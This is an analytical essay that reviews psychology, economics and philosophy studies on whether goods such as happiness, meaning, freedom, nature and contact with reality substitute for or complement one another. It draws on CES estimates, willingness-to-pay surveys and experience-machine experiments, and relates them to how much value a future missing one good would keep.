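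Philosophers are divided as well. *Can there be overly meaningful lives?* distinguishes feeling that one's life is meaningful from its being meaningful, and holds that someone can have either without the other. Its example is Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who discovered that handwashing prevents infection, who was depressed and could not feel the meaning his life had. It also argues that meaning has many sources, and that people who lose their career or their art can still have a meaningful life through a high degree of one or two others, such as love. On that view, the sources of meaning are good substitutes for one another, even if meaning itself has no substitute. Whether a good counts as essential may then depend on how broadly one defines it. In a future without painting, music could make up for the loss, but that doesn't show that anything could make up for losing every source of meaning.

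### Fulfilled but immoral

Objective worth seemed optional in the dictionary case. But in their last two experiments, Prinzing, De Freitas and Fredrickson found that people do not regard a life of morally bad activity as meaningful, even if the person living it finds it fulfilling.

Jonathan Phillips and colleagues (2017) found something similar for happiness, which psychologists usually define purely by how people feel. Respondents were less willing to call an immoral person happy than a decent person described as having the same good feelings. Academics who study happiness showed the effect too. The experiments gave evidence against the explanation that people like to believe the wicked suffer. In other experiments, a bad character made most respondents much less likely to say that someone had a good life, but did not change their judgments of the person's happiness or wellbeing. So it's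 unclear whether morality is part of the ordinary idea of happiness. There is stronger evidence that it is part of the ordinary idea of a good life. *The folk conception of the good life*, a dissertation that used several methods, likewise concluded that both morality and success may be key to that judgment.

No amount of pleasure seems to redeem a cruel life, which fits the view that some goods are essential. It also fits an additive valuation, because cruelty is bad in itself, not merely the lack of a good, and may subtract more than the pleasure adds. The dictionary copier is a better comparison for the fragility thesis, because copying is worthless but harmless, and respondents did give that person credit for fulfilment. A future of contented, pointless lives would probably disappoint many people, but on this evidence they would not rate it as low as a future of contented torturers.

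### Extra years that lower the rating

Ed Diener, Derrick Wirtz and Shigehiro Oishi (2001) varied the length of a life as well as its quality. Their respondents read about a woman called Jen, who was extremely happy until she died suddenly and painlessly in a car accident. In another version, she lived five more years that were pleasant but less happy than the earlier ones. Respondents rated the longer life lower. Diener and colleagues called this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died in a car crash at 24. Respondents also rated a terrible life higher when it had extra years that were bad, but not as bad as the rest. The researchers named this effect after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, the Russian novelist who survived the Soviet labour camps.

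The example below shows why these results fit averaging. Each year gets a score from −10 to +10, and Jen is assumed to die at 30 in the short version.

| Life | Sum over all years | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years at +9 | 270 | 9.0 |
| 30 years at +9, then 5 at +6 | 300 | 8.6 |
| 30 years at −9 | −270 | −9.0 |
| 30 years at −9, then 5 at −6 | −300 | −8.6 |

Adding up the years makes the longer happy life better and the longer miserable life worse, but respondents judged the opposite. Multiplying average quality by length gives the same totals, so it fails too. The product can fit the ratings if extra length matters less and less, but in this example the rating falls only if length is raised to a power below about one third. Jen's life got much the same ratings whether she died at 30 or at 60, and if length doesn't count at all, the product is just average quality.

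Respondents may not have weighted every year equally. Diener and colleagues set out to test whether people judge a life as they often judge a painful medical procedure, by its most intense moment and its end. The added mild years leave the peak unchanged but make the end less happy. Fuhrer and Cova's result suggests another explanation, that people dislike a life story that declines toward the end. Moving the mild years to Jen's childhood would help separate both explanations from plain averaging, because the average would be just as low but the life would end at its best.

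The psychologist Daniel Kahneman reports in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that the effect persisted when the same people judged both versions of Jen's life, though he had suspected it would not. The feeling that the extra years spoiled the life was, he writes, overwhelming. Still, hardly anyone would advise Jen at 30 to refuse five pleasant years. When people rate a finished life, they seem to judge something like its overall standard, which can differ from what they would choose for the person living it.

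That difference matters for judgments of the long-run future. Someone who averages will rate a world with a billion superb lives above the same world with ten billion good lives added, even though the addition makes nobody worse off. If people judge descriptions of futures this way, a future they rate low may only be mediocre on average, and could still contain a huge amount of what they value.

### What readers make of a short description

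Most vignette experiments compare ratings from different people, each of whom has read about one life, so respondents choose their own standard of comparison. Michael Birnbaum showed in 1999 that when each person rated the size of only one number, 9 was rated larger than 221, presumably because 9 is large for a single-digit number and 221 is small for a three-digit one. Similarly, someone who reads about a dull, badly paid job may compare it with other dull, badly paid jobs and give it a moderate score. This raises the ratings of the worst lives by an unknown amount. Because the interaction includes the rating of the life with neither good, inflating that rating can make the goods look more like complements than they are.

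Readers' feelings about the character may also affect their ratings. When Scollon and King asked jurors how lazy the stranger seemed, the person who was happy in a meaningless job scored highest, at 2.84 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.59 for someone unhappy in a meaningless job and 2.09 for someone with both happiness and meaning. Scollon and King suggest that readers saw the contented person as making no effort to escape. If irritation lowers the rating of a happy but meaningless life, happiness and meaning will look like complements, even though readers object to the person's attitude rather than the combination of goods. Sympathy for an unhappy person would have the opposite effect, but the adults in the second experiment did not show much of it. They gave the unhappy person 5.79 and the happy one 7.01 on a scale from 1 for hell to 10 for heaven.

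The "low" levels are also not very low. In 1998, the poorer strangers had lower-middle-class incomes, and money had almost no effect on the students' ratings. When Scollon and King added a group with incomes under $10,000, money mattered, but only at the bottom. The average desirability was 8.18 for the lowest income, 10.40 for the middle one and 10.61 for the highest. Without the lowest group, the results would have suggested that money hardly matters. The experiments in this series may similarly understate the importance of happiness and meaning, because none of them tested levels lower than those of someone with a bad job.

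Even at the lowest income, the person has a university degree and a job. The strangers with "meaningless" lives had said only that their jobs lacked meaning, so any of them could have had a family they loved.

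## Choices between a missing good and an abundant one

People rating a described life can mark every good thing as desirable, but a choice forces them to accept less of one good to get more of another. *Would you choose to be happy?* (Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos, 2017) describes an earlier experiment that offered people a job paying $80,000 a year with about 7.5 hours of sleep a night, or one paying $140,000 with about 6 hours. Someone who finds the two jobs equally attractive values the extra 1.5 hours of sleep a night as much as the extra $60,000 a year. Economists call hypothetical choices stated preferences and real ones revealed preferences.

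A single rate of exchange provides almost no evidence about substitution. The table uses the CES formula with two equally weighted goods, happiness and freedom, to show how much happiness a person would give up for a small extra unit of freedom.

| σ | Equal amounts of both | 4 times as much happiness as freedom | 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (perfect substitutes) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
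| 2 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 16 | 10,000 |

Everyone in the table gives the same answer when they have equal amounts of both goods. Researchers can tell them apart only by asking again at another level, and they need a third or fourth level to test whether the CES formula fits. A soaring price does not make a good essential. At σ = 2, the price of freedom rises without limit as freedom runs out, but neither good is essential.

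### Many aspects of wellbeing, one starting point

In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2012; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2014), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues compiled 136 aspects of wellbeing from works of philosophy, psychology and economics. They had about 4,600 Americans choose between pairs of options that differed on two to six aspects over the next four years. On each of these aspects, one option was "slightly", "somewhat" or "much" higher than the other, and everything else stayed the same.

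The researchers estimated how much a gain in each aspect moved people's choices, and found 0.46 for the wellbeing of oneself and one's family, 0.40 for being a good, moral person, and 0.32 for having a meaningful life. A gain in personal and family wellbeing therefore counted about 1.4 times as much as a similar gain in meaning. When respondents voted on imaginary national policies instead, freedom from corruption, injustice and abuse of power had the greatest weight.

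These rates cannot show whether any two aspects are complements. Respondents judged changes from their own current lives, and the survey neither measured nor varied that starting point. The analysis also assumes that aspects don't interact. Benjamin and colleagues chose this assumption because the number of comparisons grows exponentially with the number of aspects, and because they expected people to judge situations far from their own less reliably. With 136 aspects, there are 9,180 pairs to test.

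"Slightly higher" moved choices about 75% as far as "much higher" did, and "somewhat higher" about 83% as far. This pattern could reflect steeply diminishing returns, or respondents who noticed which option was ahead but paid little attention to by how much, so it is weak evidence for either explanation.

Benjamin and colleagues explain what one can infer from the rates at which someone would trade goods today. If preferences are convex, which roughly means that people like a balanced mixture at least as much as the extremes, then any option that looks worse at those rates is worse, however distant it is, but an option that looks better might not be. Suppose someone has 5 units each of happiness and freedom, and would swap them one for one. At today's rates, a future with 11 units of happiness and no freedom is a gain from 10 to 11. At σ = 2, it is a loss from 20 to 11. An optimizer that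 learned human values only from small everyday trade-offs could mistake this loss for a gain.

### Happiness against health, money and career

Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos asked almost 13,000 people in Britain and the United States about much bigger differences. Each question offered a choice between a life with high wellbeing and a low level of something else, and a life with low wellbeing and a high level of it. One choice was between a satisfied life without enough money to get by and an unsatisfied life with enough.

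About three-fifths of answers favoured the life with more wellbeing, but the share varied widely depending on the other good. When the British respondents chose between short descriptions, 77% preferred satisfaction with life to career success, and between 61% and 66% preferred it to income, family or education, but only 31% preferred it to physical health. Longer descriptions narrowed the gap. One choice was between a healthy but grumpy man, who rated his happiness 4 out of 10, and a cheerful man with a painful chronic disease, who rated his 8.

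Adler and colleagues varied the levels within each question, but they showed people only two of the four combinations needed to find an interaction, leaving out a life with both goods and a life with neither. If happiness alone is worth 6 and health alone is worth 5, people would choose happiness whether having both was worth 7 or 20. The survey also offered no life with moderate amounts of both. Someone who judges a life by its scarcest good would find the two lopsided lives almost equally bad but would still have to choose one, and so would give the same kind of answer as someone willing to trade one good for the other.

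The low levels were also well above zero, and it isn't clear that people took the descriptions literally. In the British sample, people in the highest income group were about 10 percentage points less likely than those in the lowest to choose the life with more wellbeing. On the pairs that involved income, richer people again tended to choose the life with more income. If people assessed only the two lives described, their own income should affect their choices only through their tastes.

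*Better the devil you know* (Adler, Dolan and colleagues, 2021) found the same for health among about 4,000 people. Healthier respondents tended to choose the healthy life, and happier ones the happy life. Respondents' own physical health was the best predictor of their choices. The share who chose happiness rose only slightly when respondents were reminded that many people with chronic illness adapt and live fulfilling lives.

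Diminishing returns would predict that people want more of what they lack, but the opposite happened. People who care about health may look after it, or people may find it worse to give up something they have than never to have had it. People in poor health may also know from experience that they can live with poor health. If any of these explanations is right, researchers can't use respondents' actual circumstances in place of starting levels set by an experiment.

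Van de Wetering and colleagues came closer to testing for complements in *Health or Happiness?* (2016). They asked roughly 1,000 people in the Netherlands which of two groups of patients to treat, and specified each group's health and happiness before and after treatment. They concluded that both goods should count in decisions about care. This kind of design can reveal complements if it includes enough combinations of health and happiness, because it can show whether people value a gain in happiness more for healthy patients than for sick ones.

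### From willingness to pay to σ

Environmental economists have estimated σ directly, because they want to know whether growing wealth can make up for shrinking forests and disappearing species. Their data come from surveys that ask people how much they would pay to protect or improve something in nature. Suppose C is a person's consumption of ordinary goods, E is the amount of nature they enjoy, and the weights in the CES formula are α and 1 − α. The amount of consumption they would give up for a small extra unit of nature is then

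((1 − α)/α) × (C/E)^(1/σ)

If nature stays the same and consumption rises by 1%, willingness to pay rises by 1/σ percent. Economists call 1/σ the income elasticity of willingness to pay. If nature and consumption were perfect substitutes, rich and poor people would offer the same amount. At σ = 1, someone twice as rich would offer twice as much, and at σ = 0.5, four times as much.

Drupp, Turk and colleagues (2023), in *Global evidence on the income elasticity of willingness to pay*, collected 735 pairs of average income and average willingness to pay from 396 studies in 74 countries. They estimated an elasticity of 0.59, so doubling income raises willingness to pay by about half. This gives a σ of 1.70 (95% confidence interval 1.38 to 2.22). They call nature and ordinary goods substitutes because environmental economists use that word for a σ above 1. But the interaction is still positive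 under the CES formula, so the estimate implies only that nature is not essential.

To calculate the share of value kept when an optimizer leaves out nature, we need both σ and the share of the budget that nature should ideally get. We can't infer that budget share from the surveys, so the table gives the result for three possible shares.

| Estimate | σ | Value kept if nature's ideal share is 1% | If 10% | If half |
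|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drupp and colleagues, all services of nature | 1.70 | 99% | 86% | 37% |
| Low end of their interval | 1.38 | 97% | 76% | 16% |
| High end of their interval | 2.22 | 99% | 92% | 57% |
| Spiritual and religious value of nature | 1.15 | 94% | 50% | 1% |
| Richest quarter of their data | 0.52 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The main estimate implies a serious loss only when the missing good deserves a large part of the budget. But it comes from one kind of good, and the estimates for particular services vary widely. Spiritual and religious value comes closest to being essential. Its estimated σ is based on only 57 observations, so the true value could well be below 1.

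If the last row is right, people treat nature as replaceable while they are poor and as essential once they are rich. That is worrying, because a long-run future would presumably be much richer than any country today. However, the elasticities for the poorer and richer halves of the data were almost identical, at 0.68 and 0.71, and only the top quarter stood out. The standard error for that quarter is large enough that σ could be anywhere between about 0.3 and 1.2. Drupp and colleagues conclude only that there is some evidence that the elasticity rises with income.

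Drupp and colleagues mention several other reasons for caution. When they leave out most of the controls for differences between studies, their estimate of the elasticity falls to 0.38, which implies a σ of 2.6. People answering such surveys may also anchor on the amounts suggested to them, which would hide some of the effect of income and make σ look too high. Drupp and colleagues also know of no systematic test of whether the CES formula fits better than the alternatives.

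The data have a deeper problem as a test of the fragility thesis. These studies vary the abundant good by comparing people with different incomes, but they mostly measure the value of small changes from the present state of nature. Where a survey asked about several sizes of change, Drupp and colleagues kept the smallest. Suppose people need some minimum amount of nature, E₀, and only the amount above it can be traded. Willingness to pay then depends on C/(E − E₀) instead of C/E, but a 1% rise in consumption still raises it by 1/σ percent. The surveys would therefore yield the same 0.59 with or without a minimum, although nature would be essential only if there were one.

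Drupp (2016), in *Limits to substitution between ecosystem services and manufactured goods*, built such a minimum into the formula. In his calculations, the average σ starts at about 2 and declines over time towards complementarity as nature's services get closer to the minimum. So although losing one good in ten leaves 90% of the value at σ = 2, that figure doesn't show what happens near the minimum. For most goods, nobody has measured where the minimum lies or whether it exists, so an estimate of σ from today's conditions can't rule out a sharp loss of value as goods become scarcer.

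### Keeping money or passing it on

In *Giving According to GARP* (2002), James Andreoni and John Miller asked 176 students to divide tokens worth real money between themselves and an anonymous stranger, and varied what a token was worth to each. In one round, a token was worth three times as much to the stranger as to the student. The two goods are one's own income and someone else's, and changing the exchange rate between them lets us estimate σ. When a token is worth more to the stranger, people pass more tokens if σ is above 1, and fewer if σ is below 1 because fewer are enough.

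Nearly all the students chose as if they were maximizing some stable valuation, but these valuations varied widely from student to student. Andreoni and Miller assigned each student to the nearest of three patterns.

| Pattern | Share of students | Share who fitted exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 47% | 23% |
| Perfect substitutes (give each token to whoever gains most) | 22% | 6% |
| Fixed proportion (equal payoffs at any exchange rate) | 30% | 14% |

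Among the students who fitted a pattern only roughly, the estimated σ was about 2.6 for those nearest to keeping everything, 3.0 for those nearest to perfect substitutes and 0.74 for those nearest to a fixed proportion. Suppose a token is worth the same to the student and the stranger, and an optimizer ignores the stranger. With the estimated weights, it preserves about 97% of the value by the standards of the mostly selfish students, about 85% for those near perfect substitutes and none for those near a fixed proportion. An average σ for the whole group would describe hardly any of the students.

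Students who treated the two incomes as perfect substitutes would lose nothing in this round. But if a token was worth three times as much to the stranger, an optimizer that kept every token would lose two-thirds of the value, even by these students' standards. Easy substitution protects against a missing good only if the remaining goods take about as few resources to produce.

When a student kept all the tokens, the stranger got nothing from the experiment but still had other money to live on. Some of the students who insisted on equal payoffs were probably following a norm about fair division, and might have been willing to let two people's total incomes differ.

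### Refusing to trade at any price

Surveys of willingness to pay cannot detect an essential good, because no one can offer more money than they have. The economist Michael Hanemann showed in 1991 that people may want far more money to give up a public good than they would pay to keep it, especially when it has few substitutes. If it has none, no payment may be enough. The most direct evidence that a good is essential is therefore that people refuse to give it up for any amount of money.

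Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca studied such refusals in *Protected Values* (1997). They asked people about acts such as destroying natural forests and driving species to extinction, and some respondents said that no benefit could justify them. Baron and Spranca call a value protected if people resist trading it off in this way. These people often thought that doing a little harm was as wrong as doing a lot. They also tended to think they were more responsible for their own violations than for other people's, and to feel angry at the idea of a trade.

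This suggests that protected values are largely rules about what one may do. Someone who refuses to destroy a forest for any sum need not think that a world where the forest never grew is almost worthless, and the fragility thesis is about how good such worlds are. If the amount of forest destroyed doesn't matter to them, their refusal also fits the CES formula badly, because at a σ of 1 or below, losing 1% of an essential good is much less bad than losing all of it.

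People can also refuse a trade partly to avoid looking bad. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Philip Tetlock and colleagues described a hospital administrator deciding whether to spend a million dollars to save a sick boy. Readers thought worse of him if he deliberated for long, even if he saved the boy, but they thought better of him for deliberating when he had to choose between two sick children. Respondents who know that considering a trade looks bad have a reason to reject it at once, whatever they would choose if they had to.

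Many refusals soften when researchers ask further questions. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Baron and Sarah Leshner found that people were less likely to call a value absolute after thinking about possible counterexamples. Participants would also accept a trade if the harm to the protected value was small or unlikely enough. Tetlock reports that a substantial minority of those who opposed a market in human organs moderated their opposition after learning that the market was the only way to save certain lives and that there would be safeguards for the poor.

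Someone who would give up a good for a large enough benefit doesn't treat it as essential, but someone who only accepts a small risk of losing it may still do so. Under the multiplicative formula, a world without freedom is worth 0, which is very bad but not infinitely bad, so a person with those values would accept a one-in-a-million chance of it for a modest gain. Only someone for whom worth falls without limit as freedom disappears, as in the logarithmic formula, would have to refuse every such risk.

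What the person gets in return also matters. Most counterexamples that persuade people involve another value that they take just as seriously, such as human lives. Someone who refuses money for a forest might still give up the forest to save a city. Money is a poor stand-in for the far greater happiness, knowledge or life that a future without freedom would offer, so refusals to sell a value for money probably overstate how many people regard it as essential in the sense that matters here.

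### Compromise and enough

If moral values had no common scale, people would not be able to balance them consistently. Ricardo Guzmán, María Teresa Barbato, Daniel Sznycer and Leda Cosmides (2022) tested this in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments*. They described a war in which bombing cities would kill more civilians but save soldiers by ending the war sooner, and varied how many soldiers each civilian death would save. Many respondents judged it right to sacrifice some civilians, but not as many as possible. Their judgments across the versions mostly passed the consistency test that Andreoni and Miller used.

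Compromise counts against perfect substitution, which implies that people will choose one extreme or the other unless the exchange rate makes them indifferent. But it doesn't show whether σ is above or below 1. To find out, a researcher has to see whether people sacrifice more or less in total when each sacrifice achieves more, as with the tokens. The respondents who rejected any sacrifice at every exchange rate might also be following a rule against killing, so a war scenario is an awkward test of how people combine goods.

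Matthew Hornsey and colleagues (2018) found a different limit to substitution. In *How Much Is Enough in a Perfect World?*, they asked two samples, of 2,392 and 6,239 people from many countries, what level of happiness, pleasure, freedom, health and several other goods they would choose for themselves if nothing stood in the way. Many people stopped short of the maximum. The median ideal lifespan was about 90 years, or about 120 if a pill guaranteed eternal youth, and the median ideal IQ was about 130. People from cultures that emphasize context and contradiction more, such as those of China and Japan, chose lower levels for themselves but not for the ideal society.

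If people want no more than a certain amount of happiness, happiness beyond that amount can't make up for missing freedom. The CES formula has no such ceiling, so a σ estimated at ordinary levels would overstate how well an abundant good can make up for a missing one. But people may have chosen these ideals for themselves because they doubted that anyone could live with more, or because asking for everything felt greedy. A future can also contain more happiness by having more happy people, and these answers give little evidence that people want a limit on that.

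### An experiment that includes zero

None of these studies tested what people choose when one good is absent and the amount of another varies widely. An experiment could do this by measuring freedom as the number of hours a day in which people decide for themselves what to do, and happiness as the number in which they feel happy. Each good could be set at zero, three minutes, one hour, five hours or ten hours, which gives 25 possible worlds with the same health, length of life and population.

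In the main questions, people would choose between a world with equal amounts of happiness and freedom and one with ten happy hours a day and no freedom. The amounts in the first world would shrink from one question to the next. If the two goods have equal weights and the CES formula holds, doubling both goods doubles a world's value, so the answers translate directly into a share of value kept.

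| Starting world (happiness and freedom each) | Happiness on offer, compared with the start | A refusal implies σ below | A future without freedom then keeps less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 2 times | Any finite number | 100% |
| 1 hour | 10 times | 1.43 | 20% |
| 3 minutes | 200 times | 1.15 | 1% |

The last column comes from comparing budgets. An optimizer that ignores freedom can spend freedom's half of the budget on happiness, doubling the amount produced. If a person would need 200 times as much happiness to make up for the lost freedom, twice as much gives them 1% of the value. The fragility thesis requires respondents to prefer three happy minutes and three free minutes a day to ten happy hours without freedom. Refusing the trade at one hour is already a strong preference, but it is compatible with a future that keeps almost a fifth of its value.

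The same respondents would answer the reverse questions, in which happiness is missing, because a person may regard only freedom or only happiness as essential. They would also choose between coin tosses. Half the tosses would have a low level of zero and half a low level of one hour, to measure interactions near the bottom of the scale as well as in the middle. Some respondents would read about each world as a loss of freedom from a good starting point and others as a gain in happiness from a poor one, because people choosing between gambles over money and years of life reversed their preferences when gains became losses.

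A survey needs to describe zero freedom concretely, for example by saying that an authority assigns everyone's work, home, friends and reading. Respondents will tend to assume that such people are secretly miserable, so the survey has to explain why they are not, and then ask how happy respondents imagined them to be. Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos had a separate group rate how believable the lives they described were, and only about 15% doubted each one, according to a summary on the London School of Economics blog. More people would probably doubt a happy world without any freedom.

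People may also think of freedom as partly a kind of happiness, or the reverse. Benjamin and colleagues propose testing for such overlap by comparing the value of a joint gain in two aspects with the sum of the values of separate gains. If the joint gain is worth less, respondents have counted the overlapping part only once. Benjamin and colleagues apply the test to small gains, where it makes almost no difference whether the aspects are complements or substitutes. With large gains, either overlap or substitution could make the joint gain worth less, so the experiment would need both small and large gains.

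Anyone who refused every offer would be asked why, whether they could think of an exception, and whether they would still refuse if the alternative to the unfree world were extinction. A second interview a few weeks later would show how many of them still refuse. The analysis would classify each person separately, as Andreoni and Miller did, instead of fitting a single σ to everyone. If 30% of people treat freedom as essential, about 900 respondents are enough to estimate that share to within three percentage points.

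Benjamin and colleagues' worry that people judge unfamiliar situations badly applies to this experiment too, because hardly anyone has lived with no freedom at all. Former prisoners and people who grew up under very strict regimes have come closest. If their answers at zero and three minutes resembled everyone else's, there would be more reason to trust the answers of people who had only imagined those conditions.

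## The experience machine

Since 1974, philosophers have asked people to consider a life that lacks one good entirely. That year, the American philosopher Robert Nozick described the experience machine in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Neuropsychologists could stimulate a person's brain so that the person seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while their body floated in a tank. The person would choose the experiences in advance and, once inside, would believe they were real. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would have to stay outside to look after others. Nozick asked whether one should plug in, and expected most people to refuse.

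Nozick was arguing against hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it. A hedonist should prefer the machine to an ordinary life, so widespread refusal looks like evidence against hedonism. Philosophy Break's *Does Nozick's Experience Machine Refute Hedonism?* quotes his conclusion that something matters to us in addition to experience. This is much weaker than the claim that contact with reality is essential, since enough pleasure might still make up for the lack of that contact.

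The machine offers a great deal of pleasure and no contact with reality, while ordinary life offers a moderate amount of both. Choosing between them is therefore one question from the compensation test, asked at a single, unspecified level of pleasure. The choice also closely resembles Yudkowsky's case of a mind that wants the feelings of discovery and love, whether or not the discovery and love are real.

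### Three ways to value the machine

Suppose an ordinary life contains 5 units of pleasure (P) and 5 of contact with reality (R). The table gives the worth of that life, an unhappy real life and three machines under three valuations. These values can be compared only within a column.

| Life | Additive, with extra weight on reality: P + 2R | Pleasure stops counting at 8: min(P, 8) + R | Reality essential: P × R |
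|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life (P = 5, R = 5) | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Unhappy real life (P = 1, R = 5) | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| Machine with P = 10 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Machine with P = 20 | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| Machine with P = 1,000 | 1,000 | 8 | 0 |

Someone with an ordinary life would refuse a machine offering 10 units of pleasure under all three valuations, so the refusal doesn't show which one they hold. Someone who simply gives reality extra weight would accept at 20 units. Someone for whom pleasure stops counting past some point would refuse even 1,000 units, although the two goods do not interact in their valuation. But if their real life were unhappy, they would plug in, because they would value the machine at 8 and their real life at 6. Someone for whom reality is essential would refuse even then.

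Refusing the machine at every level of pleasure therefore rules out the first valuation, but ruling out the second also requires refusing it when one's life is unhappy. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, Nozick discouraged that comparison by asking readers not to consider whether the machine would be better than a life of torture. That made sense for his purpose, since a non-hedonist might well prefer the machine to torture.

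The three valuations also differ in how bad they make the machine. The person who stops counting pleasure at 8 turns the machine down, but still thinks a life in it is worth 80% as much as an ordinary life. Only the last column supports the claim that a future of such lives would be worth almost nothing.

### Why people refuse

*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports that 66 of 79 first-year students (84%) preferred reality when they read Nozick's 1974 version. In 2018, the philosophers Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven used a shorter description and found that 71% preferred reality.

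Many students gave reasons Nozick had tried to exclude. About a third of those who refused did not accept the premises, for example because they thought the machine might break down. Another tenth gave reasons that Weijers attributed to an overactive imagination, such as the machine being scary or unnatural. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is unfair to count unnaturalness as a mistaken reason, because the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing. Some students also said they had responsibilities to others, although the question stated that others could plug in.

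Ben Bramble argued in 2016 that the experience machine might replace a person's consciousness with a different one, which would amount to killing them. People who share that worry may refuse to plug in because they want to survive, whether or not they value contact with reality.

The most discussed explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, illustrates it with experiments in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random. Only about 10% accepted a free swap. In another study, two groups of electricity customers chose between six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of each group chose the combination labelled as their current one, and only 6% chose the other group's. Plugging in means giving up the only life one has ever known, so the same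 bias could lead someone who puts no value on reality to refuse.

### People who are already in the machine

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the situation to test this explanation. American students imagined being told that they had spent their lives in an experience machine by mistake. An official apologizes and says that the machine was meant for someone else (quoted in McConnell Center, *a response to experience machine*, 2022). The students could stay, with no memory of the conversation, or go back to their real lives. De Brigard told each group of 24 students something different about those real lives.

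When participants were told that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, 87% said they would stay in the machine. When they were told that they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50% said they would stay. When they were told only that their real life was not at all like the life they had experienced, 59% said they would stay. Basil Smith tried a similar version on a more varied sample from two countries, and 71% said they would stay.

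None of the valuations in the table can explain the result for Monaco. The artist's life is real and sounds very pleasant, so anyone choosing only on pleasure and reality should leave the machine. Half the students chose to stay, so something else must have influenced them. Status quo bias is one candidate. Another is that leaving would have meant losing everyone they knew, which Smith raised as an objection to the design. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard 2025) adds risk aversion, which could also favour the familiar life in both versions of the story.

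The prison result is more relevant to the fragility thesis, because the alternative to the machine is a bad real life. Anyone for whom contact with reality is essential should choose prison, as long as life there contains at least a little of every other essential good. Hardly anyone did. But the same forces that kept students from choosing Monaco also kept them from choosing prison, and a prisoner lacks freedom as well as pleasure. The 37-point difference between the two groups is a better measure of how much the quality of the real life mattered, since both groups started in the machine. With only 24 students in each group, the true difference could be from about 14 to 61 points.

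The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the fall in the share choosing reality, from a large majority to 13% in the prison story, to the reversal of Nozick's question. This exaggerates the bias, because the prison story changes the quality of real life as well as the starting point.

### Choosing for a stranger

Weijers tried to remove the bias in both directions. In his version, a stranger called Boris has just discovered that he has spent half his life in the machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. He must now choose one for good and will forget having chosen. Students had to say which was better for Boris, ignoring the effects on anyone else. About 80 took part, and 54.5% chose the machine, compared with 16% who chose it in Nozick's own version.

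*Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018), a set of slides for a later workshop, divides the gap of about 40 points into three steps. Rewriting the story to remove distractions, while still asking people about themselves, accounted for 16 points. Asking about a stranger instead added 12, and giving the stranger an equal history in the machine and in reality added another 12.

Some of these steps also changed how much pleasure was at stake. In the rewritten story, readers had already tried the machine and found its experiences "vastly more enjoyable and varied". In the final version, nearly all of Boris's most enjoyable experiences had happened in the machine and nearly all of his least enjoyable ones in reality, so a reader could reasonably conclude that his real life was going badly. Under the additive valuation in the table, moving from a machine with 10 units of pleasure to one with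 20 changes the choice even without bias. So we can't tell how much of the 40-point gap is due to removing bias and how much to a better offer.

Choosing for someone else also differs from choosing for oneself. People may think that others should have a pleasant life while holding themselves to a higher standard, or they may be reluctant to impose their own preference for reality on a stranger, and neither attitude is a bias.

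An earlier run of the experiment, in 2011, adds a little evidence about another good, autonomy. In that version, people in the machine still made autonomous decisions, while in the later version they only felt as if they did. With real autonomy, 60% of 124 students chose the machine for Boris, 6 points more than in the later run. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, so there is no sign that autonomy inside the machine mattered much to these readers.

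### What contact with reality includes

The phrase "contact with reality" covers several goods. On his blog Hands and Cities, Carlsmith complains that discussions of the machine usually leave out whether the simulated world contains other conscious people, how wrong its inhabitants are about that world and the real one, and whether they know they are in a machine. A person who would refuse to live among simulated people who aren't conscious might accept a simulated world shared with their friends. Someone who would refuse both may care about the truth itself.

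In 2018, Weijers tested how much other people matter to this choice. He asked 140 Americans whether they should accept a permanent place in a single-person machine, where they would meet only enhanced imitations of their favourite people. He told them to ignore the effects on others, and 42% said they should accept. He told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already accepted places in machines of their own. Those who stayed outside would never see their family and friends again, but those who plugged in would meet convincing imitations of them. In this group, 68% said they should accept.

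The share choosing reality fell from 58% to 32%, which Weijers takes to mean that losing one's relationships makes reality about half as valuable. But the share of people who choose reality doesn't measure how much any of them values it. The second version is more useful as another test of whether people choose the machine when their real life is worse. Losing one's family doesn't make life any less real, so anyone for whom contact with reality is essential should still refuse the machine, as about a third of respondents did. At least some of the others seem to have understood "reality" in the first version to mean mostly the people in it.

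Weijers also looked for traits that predicted people's answers. In the first version, people who had felt depressed in the past week or were interested in virtual reality were more likely to accept the machine. Those who reported a more flourishing life were more likely to refuse. This fits the first two valuations in the table, under which the machine looks better to someone whose real life contains less pleasure. But Weijers described the exercise as "fishing", because he tried many traits without correcting for how many he tried.

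Hindriks and Douven changed the method of delivery instead. When they replaced the machine with a pill, the share accepting rose from 29% to 53%. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this is no longer the same choice, because the pill greatly increases pleasure and leaves perception of the world intact. That difference is useful for studying how goods combine. Contact with reality rises from zero to nearly normal, and acceptance rises by 24 points, as one would expect if people value reality. Yet 47% still refused the pill, which would take away little or none of their contact with reality. They may have wanted their feelings to fit what was happening around them, distrusted drugs, or felt that they already had enough pleasure. Some of the people who refuse the machine probably have the same reasons, in which case their refusals are only partly about reality.

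### Philosophers and everyone else

Philosophers are used to respecting the terms of a thought experiment, but they refuse at about the same rate as Weijers's students did. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for its 2020 survey, 77% of 1,642 philosophers accepted or leaned towards not entering the machine, 13% accepted or leaned towards entering it, and 10% gave some other answer. In PhilPapers' *Editors' thoughts*, the organizers wonder whether they should have asked what it would be rational to do. A person can think it rational to plug in and still know that they wouldn't.

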